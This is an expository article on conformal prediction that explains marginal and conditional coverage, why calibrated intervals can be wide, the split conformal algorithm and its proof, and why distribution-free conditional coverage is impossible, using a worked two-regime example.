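# Marginal and conditional coverage in conformal prediction, and why calibrated intervals can be wide

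## Prediction intervals, coverage and width

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a forecast. It measures how far a forecasting model missed on data kept out of its training, and uses those misses to turn each new forecast into an interval. On average over all cases, the intervals contain the true value at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their co-workers developed the idea from the late 1990s onwards. Much of its appeal is that the guarantee holds for any forecasting model and does not require the errors to follow a bell curve.

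However, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. A method can reach 90% coverage overall and still miss far more often on some kinds of input. Its intervals can also be too wide to act on. Explaining these problems requires some terms that predate conformal prediction.

### Intervals and quantiles

A point forecast is a single number, such as 31 gigawatts for tomorrow evening's electricity demand. A prediction interval is a range, computed before the outcome is known, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, a 90% interval for the same demand might be 28 to 34 gigawatts. Statisticians call the stated probability the nominal level and write it as 1 − α, where α is the permitted miss rate, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1.

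A confidence interval estimates an unknown constant, such as a mean, and narrows as data accumulate. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future outcome, so some of its width comes from variation in the outcome itself, which no method can remove. After a million rolls of a fair die, a gambler knows that the average roll is very close to 3.5, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6.

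The endpoints of an interval are usually quantiles. The 5% quantile of a distribution is the value below which 5% of outcomes fall, and the 95% quantile is the value below which 95% fall. For a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), these are −1.645 and 1.645. The interval [−1.645, 1.645] contains 90% of outcomes, so it is a 90% prediction interval, and its width is 3.29.

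Most forecasts also start from some input X: the weather, the hour, yesterday's price. A conditional quantile is the value below which a given fraction of outcomes falls for one fixed input. Formally, if F(y | x) is the probability that the outcome Y is at most y when X = x, the conditional quantile at level τ is the smallest y for which F(y | x) reaches τ:

q_τ(x) = inf { y : F(y | x) ≥ τ }

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) builds its ideal interval from two conditional quantiles of the outcome, C(x) = [q_{α/2}(x), q_{1−α/2}(x)]. At α = 0.1, the interval runs from the 5% to the 95% conditional quantile. It contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α at every input, and its length can vary greatly between inputs. It is also called the oracle interval because computing it requires the true distribution of the outcome for each input, which is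 known only in simulations.

The interval's length has to change with the input when the data are heteroscedastic, meaning that their spread around the prediction is not the same for every input. For example, wind is harder to forecast in unsettled weather than under stable high pressure, and share prices swing more in a crisis than in an ordinary week.

### A calm regime and a volatile one

This artificial example is simple enough to work out by hand. The input X is uniform on [0, 1]. Given X, the outcome Y is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if X is at most 0.8 and 4 if X is above 0.8. So 80% of cases fall in a calm regime and 20% in a volatile one. Y might be the daily change in a price, and X an indicator that shows in advance whether the day will be volatile.

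The best point forecast is 0 in both regimes, so a model that already predicts the average can improve only its estimate of the spread.

In the calm regime the 5% and 95% conditional quantiles are −1.645 and 1.645. Multiplying a normal variable by 4 multiplies its quantiles by 4, so in the volatile regime they are −6.58 and 6.58. The 90% oracle intervals are then:

| Regime | Share of cases | Standard deviation | Oracle interval | Width |
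| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm (X ≤ 0.8) | 80% | 1 | ±1.645 | 3.29 |
| Volatile (X > 0.8) | 20% | 4 | ±6.58 | 13.16 |

The mean width is 0.8 × 3.29 + 0.2 × 13.16 = 5.26. Half of that comes from the volatile fifth of the cases.

No shorter interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome at a given input. The normal density is highest in the middle, so shifting the interval off centre replaces likely values with less likely ones, and the interval must be longer to keep the same coverage. In the calm regime, for instance, the interval from the 2% to the 92% quantile also contains 90% of outcomes but is 3.46 wide.

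### Two meanings of 90%

Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the outcome. Marginal coverage is that probability averaged over all inputs and over the calibration data, which are held out from model fitting and used only to set the size of the intervals. Conditional coverage is the same probability for one fixed input value. Intervals are calibrated when their marginal coverage equals the nominal level.

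The oracle intervals have 90% coverage both marginally and conditionally. A forecaster who has studied only calm days might instead use the interval ±1.645 every day. Coverage on calm days is still 90%. On volatile days the interval reaches only 0.41 standard deviations either side of the centre, so it contains the outcome 32% of the time. Marginal coverage is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 78%.

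### Coverage on its own is cheap

A forecaster can achieve high coverage without skill by ignoring the input and always predicting the range from the smallest to the largest past outcome. If the n past outcomes and the next one are independent draws from one distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the next outcome is a new maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). It is a new minimum with the same probability. The range therefore covers the next outcome with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), whatever the distribution.

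In the two-regime example, an interval from the smallest to the largest of 999 past outcomes has 99.8% coverage. About 200 of those outcomes will come from volatile days, and the largest of 200 draws with standard deviation 4 is around 11 on average, so the interval will run from roughly −11 to 11. Its width of 22 is more than four times the oracle's mean width. The interval is close to useless on a calm day, when the outcome will almost certainly fall between −3 and 3.

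Real models can end up in the same place. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, ran thirteen forecasting models on a classic series of monthly airline passenger numbers and held back the last twelve months as a test. K2VAE, a neural network that generates sample futures, covered all twelve. Its intervals averaged about 826 thousand passengers in width, while the series itself, over twelve years, only ever ran from 104 thousand to 622 thousand. TimesFM-2.5, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, covered eleven of the twelve with intervals that averaged at most 126 thousand. (Both widths follow from the interval score, which equals the width when the outcome falls inside and adds a penalty when it does not.)

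K2VAE ranks first on coverage alone. But twelve months from a single run are weak evidence about coverage, because intervals with a true coverage rate of 90% would contain all twelve values more than a quarter of the time if misses were independent. The gap in width is much harder to attribute to chance. Besher and colleagues conclude that coverage alone can mislead, and that good intervals reach the nominal level with the smallest possible width.

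### The sharpest forecast, subject to calibration

The rule that intervals should be as short as possible while keeping the right coverage predates conformal prediction's popularity. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the aim of forecasting as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration comes first because a short interval is useful only if its coverage is right. Intervals are sharper when they are shorter on average. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcomes are known, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

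(Their paper deals with whole forecast distributions, of which intervals are a summary. It also uses the phrase "marginal calibration", for agreement between the average forecast distribution and the overall record of outcomes. That is a different thing from marginal coverage.)

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting to show why coverage cannot determine which forecaster is best. In each round, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Here μ represents the current state of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster knows μ and centres the forecast on it. The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and issues the same forecast every time.

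The other two forecasters know μ but issue distorted forecasts. The unfocused one mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The last, an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random among a forecast that is half a unit too high, one that is half a unit too low and one that is too spread out. Their 90% intervals performed as follows.

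| Forecaster | Coverage | Mean width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

All four forecasters have coverage within a percentage point of the nominal level, even Hamill's, whose every forecast is wrong. Their intervals differ in width. The ideal forecaster's width of 3.29 is 2 × 1.645, as in the calm regime. The climatological forecaster's intervals are √2 times as wide, or about 41% wider, because it ignores μ.

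The same pattern held outside the simulation. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the Oregon–Washington border, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The persistence method takes the latest wind speed as its forecast and bases its spread on the last 19 errors. Its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes with a mean width of 7.51 metres per second. A standard autoregressive model, which predicts from recent values of the series, covered 90.4% with a width of 6.55. A third model used readings from nearby towers to identify the current weather regime and fitted a separate forecast for each regime. It covered 88.4% with a width of 5.31.

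The third model's intervals are narrower partly because their coverage is slightly below 90%. If the model's errors were roughly normal, widening the intervals to reach 90% coverage would add about 5% to their width. They would then be about 5.6 metres per second wide, still much narrower than the other two models' intervals. The rest of the advantage comes from better information about the state of the weather.

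An average width also doesn't show how much the widths vary. When the spread of the data changes with the input, Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution of widths. In the two-regime example, the oracle's intervals have a mean width of 5.26, but none of them has exactly that width.

### Where the aim leaves room

The aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration depends on how strictly calibration is defined. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that pursuing this aim leads to the ideal forecast, but deliberately stated the conjecture loosely. They also constructed cases in which a forecaster meets one of the weaker notions of calibration and is still sharper than the ideal forecaster.

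Marginal coverage can hide poor coverage in one regime, as the two-regime example shows. Suppose the intervals are ±1.96 on calm days, with 95% coverage, and ±4.15 on volatile days, with only 70% coverage. Marginal coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, so the intervals are calibrated. Their mean width is 0.8 × 3.92 + 0.2 × 8.29 = 4.79, less than the oracle's 5.26.

Intervals can have a smaller mean width than the oracle's at the same marginal coverage by missing more often on volatile days. At the same level of coverage, one more percentage point on a volatile day takes four times as much extra width as on a calm day. Minimising mean width with marginal coverage as the only constraint therefore pushes misses into the volatile regime, where most users would least want them. So a mean width below the oracle's is a warning sign. Romano and colleagues ask for intervals that are as short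 as possible at each point in the input space, not just on average.

### Why the nominal level does not come for free

An interval labelled 90% may not cover 90% of outcomes. The usual way to compute prediction intervals is to choose the best-fitting model and apply a formula that treats that model as true. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that these intervals tend to be too narrow, because models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to the old data suggests.

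Estimating the conditional quantiles directly from data avoids the formula and lets the interval's width vary with the input. It does not guarantee coverage, because the estimates are uncertain. For some models, the estimated quantiles provably approach the true ones as the sample grows, but this gives no assurance for a finite sample. In their experiments, Romano and colleagues found that the coverage of intervals from neural networks can fall well short of the nominal level. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to correct the intervals.

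## Split conformal prediction and its marginal guarantee

Split conformal prediction is a simple way to set the width of an interval from held-out data. It gives every new interval the smallest width that would have covered about 90% of the held-out outcomes, which guarantees marginal coverage of at least 90% however small the data set.

### The algorithm

A forecaster who wants coverage of 1 − α starts with a collection of past cases, each an input X with its outcome Y. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on the subject, set out the steps essentially as follows:

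1. Split the cases into a training set and a calibration set. Call the number of calibration cases n.
2. Fit any forecasting model f on the training set alone.
3. For each calibration case, compute the absolute residual S_i = |Y_i − f(X_i)|, the distance between the forecast and the outcome.
4. Sort the n residuals and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
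5. For a new input x, issue the interval [f(x) − q, f(x) + q].

In the two-regime example, the best model forecasts 0 every day, so the residuals are the absolute daily changes. With a very large calibration set, q is close to 2.82, because 90% of absolute changes are smaller than that when 80% of days are calm and 20% are volatile. The interval is ±2.82 every day, so its width is 5.64, compared with a mean of 5.26 for the oracle. Its coverage is 90% on average, but higher on calm days than on volatile ones.

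The absolute residual is one example of a conformity score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. Many papers call it a nonconformity score because a larger value means a worse fit. The general algorithm accepts any score s(x, y) that the forecaster builds from the training set, and the prediction set contains every y whose score is at most q. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, since a poor one can make the sets uselessly large. The absolute residual always gives intervals of the same width, 2q. Other scores, such as the quantile-based score of Romano and colleagues, let the width vary with the input.

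With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest residual and nine residuals are larger. With 100 cases, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to k = 91.

With eight calibration cases and a 90% target, q should be the ninth smallest residual, because 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, but there are only eight residuals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) follows the usual convention of setting q to infinity, which makes the interval the whole real line. The forecaster could use the largest of the eight residuals instead, but coverage would then be only 8/9, or 88.9%. A finite interval requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α calibration cases, as Marques (2023) notes in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. That is at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%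 and 99 for 99%.

### Why coverage is at least 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some kinds of dependent data.

Let the new case have index n + 1 and score S_{n+1} = |Y_{n+1} − f(X_{n+1})|. This score is unknown until the outcome is observed, but the argument uses only its rank among the other scores.

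The interval contains Y_{n+1} exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q. Because the forecaster fitted f on other data, the same fixed formula turns each of the n + 1 cases into a score. If the cases are exchangeable, so are the scores. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. Then S_{n+1} is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among the scores.

S_{n+1} is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. That happens for k of the n + 1 equally likely ranks, so coverage is exactly k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and less than (n + 1)(1 − α) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

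1 − α ≤ P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Here C(X_{n+1}) is the interval for the new case. With 99 calibration cases, coverage is exactly 90%. With 100 it is 91/101, or 90.1%, and with 10 it is 10/11, or 90.9%.

The n + 1 in step 4 accounts for the new case. Without it, the 90% quantile of ten calibration scores would be the ninth smallest, and coverage would be 9/11, or about 82%. With thousands of calibration cases, the correction hardly matters.

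The lower bound still holds when some scores are equal. Breaking ties at random makes the new score's rank uniform again. If that rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores come before S_{n+1}, so the k-th smallest calibration score is at least S_{n+1} and the interval contains the outcome. Coverage is therefore at least k/(n + 1).

However, the upper bound can fail when scores tie. If the model predicts every outcome perfectly, for example, all the scores are 0 and the interval is a single point that is always right, so coverage is 100% whatever the nominal level. To correct for ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues add to the upper bound the probability that the new score ties with another. That probability is usually zero for outcomes and forecasts on a continuous scale.

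The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed the nominal level, but not how wide the intervals can be. A model with large errors has wide intervals, which are no wider than needed to cover those errors.

### Where the method came from

*Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) introduced the split version to save computation. The original form, now usually called full conformal prediction, sets no data aside. It adds each possible value of the new outcome to the data in turn, refits the model, and keeps the value if its score is not unusually large compared with the others.

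Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, construct a 50% prediction interval from ten observations drawn from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, using the sample mean as the model. They try each whole number as the eleventh observation, recompute the mean, and keep the number if its residual is among the six smallest of the eleven. The resulting interval runs from 93 to 105. This takes seconds for a sample mean, but a large neural network would have to be retrained for each candidate value and each new input.

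Papadopoulos and colleagues fitted the model once, on what they called the proper training set, and used the remaining data for calibration. Their model was ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients, and their basic score was the absolute residual. They proved validity with the rank argument, worded slightly differently. They described the calibration cases and the new case as arriving first as an unordered collection and then in a random order, and the random order alone is enough to give the result.

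The 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, developed the theory further and used the name "inductive conformal prediction". Statisticians had worked on related ideas much earlier, notably Samuel Wilks, who worked on tolerance regions in the 1940s.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for fitting the model and fewer scores for calibration. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the effect on Boston house prices. In each of 100 splits, they fitted the model on 382 houses, calibrated on 99 and tested on 25. At the 90% level, one version of their split method gave a median interval width of $9,500, against $7,500 for a version of the full method. At the 99% level, the split method gave narrower intervals, with a median width of $15,600 against $18,800.

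Coverage in this experiment was higher than theory predicts. At the nominal 90% level, the intervals with the absolute-residual score covered 93.6%, 97.5% and 97.7% of test prices for three variants of the regression. With 99 calibration cases and no ties, average coverage over random splits should be exactly 90%, and chance should move the average over 100 splits by only about 0.7 percentage points. Papadopoulos and colleagues took rates above the nominal level as confirmation that the method works, but the intervals were probably wider than the algorithm prescribes, for a reason the paper does not give. If so, part of the extra width at the 90% level may have had the same cause.

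### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee does not require a good model, because a bad model affects only the width of the interval. Suppose a software fault makes the model in the two-regime example forecast 10 every day instead of 0. The calibration residuals are then large, q is about 11.7, and the interval runs from −1.7 to 21.7. It still covers 90% of outcomes, but its width of 23.5 is more than four times the 5.64 that the correct forecast gives.

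The guarantee also requires no knowledge of the distribution. The rank argument doesn't depend on the shape of the errors, so the guarantee holds for skewed, heavy-tailed or heteroscedastic data. It also holds for any fixed n.

The marginal guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Paul and Schaffer give the example of repeated measurements that share a fixed component, such as one person's usual level, plus independent noise. The measurements are dependent, because they are all high for some people and all low for others, but their order does not matter. Cards drawn from a deck without replacement are also exchangeable but dependent.

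Exchangeability fails when the new case comes from a different population than the calibration cases. If the forecaster calibrates only on calm days, q is about 1.645, and coverage over the normal mix of days drops to the 78% computed earlier for that interval. Exchangeability also usually fails for a time series, where recent values carry more information about the next one than distant values do. Paul and Schaffer warn that the basic method does not apply to such data without modification.

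The forecaster also has to keep the calibration set out of every modelling decision. Scores from the training data can't be used instead, because a model that overfits makes smaller errors on cases it has already seen. A subtler mistake, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, is to fit two models, pick the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then calibrate it on that same set. The chosen model's calibration scores are likely to be a little low by luck, but the selection doesn't lower the new case's score in the same way, so the rank of the new score is no longer uniform and the guarantee no longer holds. Choosing the model on the training data avoids the problem.

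### What the probability averages over

The marginal guarantee averages over both calibration sets and new cases, because the rank argument treats all n + 1 scores as drawn together, with a new calibration set for each prediction. It need not average over training sets, because the proof works for any fixed model, however inaccurate.

A guarantee at each fixed input would be stronger, but it is impossible without further assumptions. Averaging over calibration sets raises a separate problem because, as Gibbs and Candès (2025) point out in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, users typically have one data set and make many predictions from it. A hospital, for example, might fit a diagnostic model to past records and apply it to thousands of new patients.

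All of those predictions share the same q. If the calibration scores happen to be low, q is too small and every interval is too narrow. Averaging over more patients does not help, because the same error in q affects all of them. The hospital would therefore want to know the coverage of the rule it is using, rather than the average coverage over calibration sets it might have had.

### Coverage with one calibration set

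Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution, and let F be the cumulative distribution function of the scores, so that F(s) is the probability that a new score is at most s. Once the calibration set is fixed, the threshold q is fixed too, and coverage is exactly F(q).

If the scores are continuous, applying F to each one gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1. F(q) is then the k-th smallest of n such numbers, so it has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage from the rank argument. The result does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it is the same for every model and data set.

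When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). At α = 0.1 this gives:

| Calibration cases | Score used as q | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9th smallest | 90% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 90% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

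The marginal guarantee is the same in all three rows, but a forecaster with nine calibration cases has almost a one-in-four chance of getting a rule that covers less than 85% of future outcomes.

The interval's width can vary even more than its coverage. In the two-regime example, ±2.09 covers 85% of outcomes and ±4.60 covers 95%. With 99 calibration cases, q falls between these values about 91% of the time. Two forecasters with the same model and the same amount of data could therefore easily publish "90% intervals" that differ in width by a factor of nearly two. Large changes are rare and occur only on volatile days, so a few unusually large or small ones move the 90th smallest score a long way.

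Marques used the Beta distribution to work out how many calibration cases a forecaster needs. At a nominal level of 90%, 128 cases give a 95% probability that coverage is within 5 percentage points of 90%. Getting within 1 point with the same probability takes 3,448 cases, and getting within half a point takes 13,821. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases, as with an opinion poll.

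About 46% of calibration sets of 99 scores give coverage below 90%. A forecaster who finds that unacceptable can use a stricter nominal level in step 4, which Angelopoulos and colleagues work out from the same Beta distribution. Taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th cuts the chance of coverage below 90% to about 2.5%. Average coverage rises to 95%, but the intervals widen, typically from about ±2.8 to about ±4.6 in the two-regime example.

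Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, addresses the same question with general bounds instead of an exact distribution. He assumes independent draws and sets q at the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores, without the n + 1 correction. He starts from Vovk's result that, for any γ > 0, coverage given the calibration set is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − e^(−2nγ²).

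Coverage can fall below 1 − α − γ only if q is below the true (1 − α − γ) quantile of the scores. This requires a fraction of at least 1 − α of the calibration scores to lie below that quantile, even though each one does so with probability at most 1 − α − γ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent yes-or-no results exceeds its expected value by a given amount, and here the bound is e^(−2nγ²).

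The margin in Vovk's bound does not depend on α, although coverage varies less when the nominal level is close to 100%. Duchi's sharper version accounts for this, and its margin is of order √(α(1 − α)/n) with high probability. For α = 0.1 and 999 calibration cases, coverage is at least 86.1% with a probability of 95% under Vovk's bound, 87.2% under Duchi's, and 88.4% under the Beta distribution. With only 99 cases, both bounds give about 78%.

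For plain split conformal prediction with continuous scores, then, the exact distribution is more useful in practice. Duchi's proof method also extends to rules whose threshold varies with the input, where no such simple formula is available. He also observes that the rate cannot be improved by much, because even testing a finished interval rule on n fresh cases could not estimate its coverage with a smaller margin of error than this.

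These results need more than exchangeability. Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are all the cards in a small deck, dealt in random order. The rank argument still applies, but the calibration cards determine the last card, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws for this part of the theory. Marques obtains the Beta distribution by assuming instead that the exchangeable sequence of future cases is infinite. The distribution then describes the fraction of those cases that the intervals cover as their number grows.

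Full conformal prediction has the same marginal guarantee as the split version, but no comparable guarantee for a fixed data set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the data produce a rule that never covers the next outcome. Average coverage across data sets is still at least 90%, because coverage on the other data sets is high enough to compensate.

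That score was designed to behave badly, and nobody would use it in practice. Gibbs and Candès studied a realistic case, ridge regression in which the number of input variables is roughly a fixed proportion of the number of cases. In that setting, the coverage of full conformal prediction for a given data set approaches the nominal level as the data grow. Split conformal prediction doesn't need this case-by-case analysis, because its coverage given the calibration set follows from the ranks of the scores alone.

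## Conditional coverage, and why it cannot be guaranteed without assumptions

The marginal guarantee averages over all inputs, but a person who reads a forecast usually cares about one input, such as a particular patient or tomorrow's weather, and would want a guarantee that holds at every input. No method can guarantee coverage at every input for all distributions of the data unless its intervals are infinitely wide.

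### Coverage at a fixed input

A method has conditional coverage at level 1 − α if, for every distribution of the data and almost every input x,

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | X_{n+1} = x) ≥ 1 − α

"Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of inputs whose total probability is zero. The probability averages over calibration sets and the new outcome, with the new input held fixed. Marginal coverage is the average of this conditional probability over all inputs, so a method with conditional coverage also has marginal coverage. Marginal coverage does not guarantee conditional coverage, because high coverage at some inputs can offset low coverage at others.

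Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who uses a patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict that their blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg. If the doctor's intervals have 95% marginal coverage, 95% of these predictions are correct across all the patients who might visit. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up 5% of the total and everyone else's predictions are correct.

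### Where the rank argument stops

The proof of the marginal guarantee relies on the new score being equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. This is true when the new case comes from the same mix of inputs as the calibration cases. Once the new input is fixed at x, its score comes from the distribution of scores at x, while the calibration scores still come from the whole mix. The ranks may then no longer be equally likely, so the proof does not establish coverage at x.

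In the two-regime example, the constant interval of ±2.82 extends 2.82 standard deviations either side of the centre on a calm day and contains 99.5% of outcomes. On a volatile day it extends only 2.82/4 = 0.705 standard deviations and contains 51.9%. Average coverage is 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.519 = 0.90, as the guarantee requires, but about 96% of misses fall on volatile days.

This is close to the worst result that the marginal guarantee allows. Misses make up 10% of all days. If all of them fell in the volatile fifth, the miss rate there would be 0.10/0.20 = 50%. More generally, a group of inputs with probability s can have a miss rate as high as α/s, or 100% if s ≤ α.

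The same arithmetic limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction α/t of inputs can have a miss rate of t or higher, so at α = 0.1 at most a fifth can have a miss rate of 50% or more. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) develops bounds of this type, which need no assumptions about the distribution. These bounds do not identify which inputs have poor coverage.

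Coverage can be low at some inputs even without a volatile regime. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, take X and Y to be independent standard normal variables. X then carries no information about Y, so the sensible 90% interval is ±1.645 at every input. Suppose a forecaster instead finds the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the (X, Y) pairs and uses its slice at each x as the interval. This region is a disc of radius 2.15, and the resulting intervals have 90% marginal coverage. At x = 0 the interval is ±2.15 and covers 97% of outcomes. At x = 1.5 it covers about 88%. Beyond x = 2.15 the interval is empty and coverage is zero.

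Uneven coverage also appears in real data, although usually in a milder form. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) applies split conformal prediction to 4,601 messages, some of them spam, with a permitted miss rate of 5%. Each prediction is a set of labels ("email", "spam", both or neither), and a miss is a set that leaves out the true label. Over eight runs the average miss rate was 5.75%, reasonably close to the target, but it was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for messages with many.

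### The impossibility theorem

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that conditional coverage without assumptions is impossible in any useful sense. Their results concern inputs that are not atoms, where an atom is a value with positive probability, such as "female" in a column that records sex. In the two-regime example, X is uniform on [0, 1], so every value has probability zero and none is an atom. In Barber and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, any method with conditional coverage at level 1 − α for all distributions produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that is not an atom. This happens under every distribution, however simple.

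*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof, applied below to the two-regime example.

Suppose a method has 90% conditional coverage for every distribution. Consider two worlds that differ only at the input x = 0.5, where the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 in the first world and uniform between −B and B, for some huge number B, in the second. With probability one, no past case has an input of exactly 0.5, so the past data have the same distribution in both worlds. The method computes its interval from the past data, so its interval at 0.5 also has the same distribution in both.

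In the second world, the interval must contain the outcome with probability at least 90%. Since the outcome is uniform, the interval must on average cover at least 90% of the range from −B to B, so its expected length is at least 1.8B. The expected length is the same in the first world, where an interval of length 3.29 would have been enough. B can be arbitrarily large, so the expected length is infinite.

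The proof works because the past data contain no information about the outcome at 0.5 unless the forecaster assumes that it is related to outcomes at other inputs. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) gives the same explanation, that when the input is continuous, every input in the data almost surely differs from the new one.

This version has a loophole, because the two worlds differ at a single input and the definition of conditional coverage allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Tibshirani and colleagues close it by requiring coverage at every input that the distribution can produce. Lei and Wasserman, like Vovk, keep the weaker definition and change the outcome over a small region around the input. If the region has probability one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that none of 999 calibration cases falls inside it, so the calibration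 data have almost the same distribution in both worlds. Shrinking the region makes the difference as small as the proof requires.

Vovk's version strengthens the result about expected length by showing that the length is infinite with probability at least 1 − α, so the result is not caused by a few unusual data sets. This bound can't be raised. For α = 0.1, a method can ignore the data and return the whole real line with probability 90% and the empty set with probability 10%. This method has exactly 90% conditional coverage at every input under every distribution.

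If outcomes have a limited range, the intervals are finite but no more useful. Tibshirani and colleagues show that their expected length is then at least 1 − α times the range. For a percentage from 0 to 100, a 90% interval would be at least 90 points long on average. Similarly, Vovk proved that when the outcome is a label, the prediction set includes each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With ten possible diagnoses, a 90% set would contain at least nine on average.

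The theorem does not apply to atoms, because the same input occurs repeatedly. Suppose the forecaster in the two-regime example records only whether a day is calm or volatile. There are then two possible inputs, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Calibrating separately on past cases of each input gives 90% coverage for both, and with enough cases the intervals are close to the oracle's.

Good conditional coverage is still possible on a particular data set, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee for all distributions. A model that has learned the two spreads correctly will cover close to 90% of outcomes in both regimes, with a mean width close to 5.26. The forecaster can't be certain of this without assuming something about the distribution.

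### What assumptions buy

Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exact conditional coverage at every input. The interval assumes that the outcome is normally distributed around a linear function of the input, with the same spread everywhere. Under that assumption, the forecast error divided by its estimated standard error follows a known distribution (Student's t) whatever the inputs are. Because the spread is the same everywhere, a case at x = 0.9 helps estimate the spread at x = 0.5.

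If the assumption is wrong, conditional coverage can fail. In the two-regime example, the variance over all days is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, so a forecaster who assumes a constant spread will estimate a standard deviation of about 2 and issue the interval ±3.29. This interval covers 99.9% of outcomes on calm days and 59% on volatile days. Lei and Wasserman found a similar problem when they predicted fuel economy from horsepower for about 400 cars. The 90% band from a linear regression had close to 90% coverage overall, but it was too wide for cars with low horsepower and too narrow for powerful ones.

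Smoothness is a weaker assumption. Lei and Wasserman assume that the conditional density of the outcome changes at no more than a fixed rate as x changes, along with some milder conditions. Cases with inputs near x are then almost as good as repeated draws at x. Their method divides the input space into small bins and applies conformal prediction separately within each bin. As the data grow and the bins shrink, coverage at every input approaches at least 1 − α, and the prediction sets approach the oracle's. The marginal guarantee still holds for any sample size, even if the smoothness assumption is false.

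The cost is a large appetite for data. With d input variables and n cases, the length by which the sets differ from the oracle's shrinks in proportion to

(log n / n)^(β / (β(d + 2) + 1))

where β measures how smooth the density is as a function of the outcome. Lei and Wasserman also proved that no method can achieve a faster rate under these assumptions. For β = 1 and one input variable the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many cases, ignoring the logarithm. With ten input variables the exponent is 1/13, and halving the error takes about 8,000 times as many. They say themselves that their bands are not suitable for problems with many inputs.

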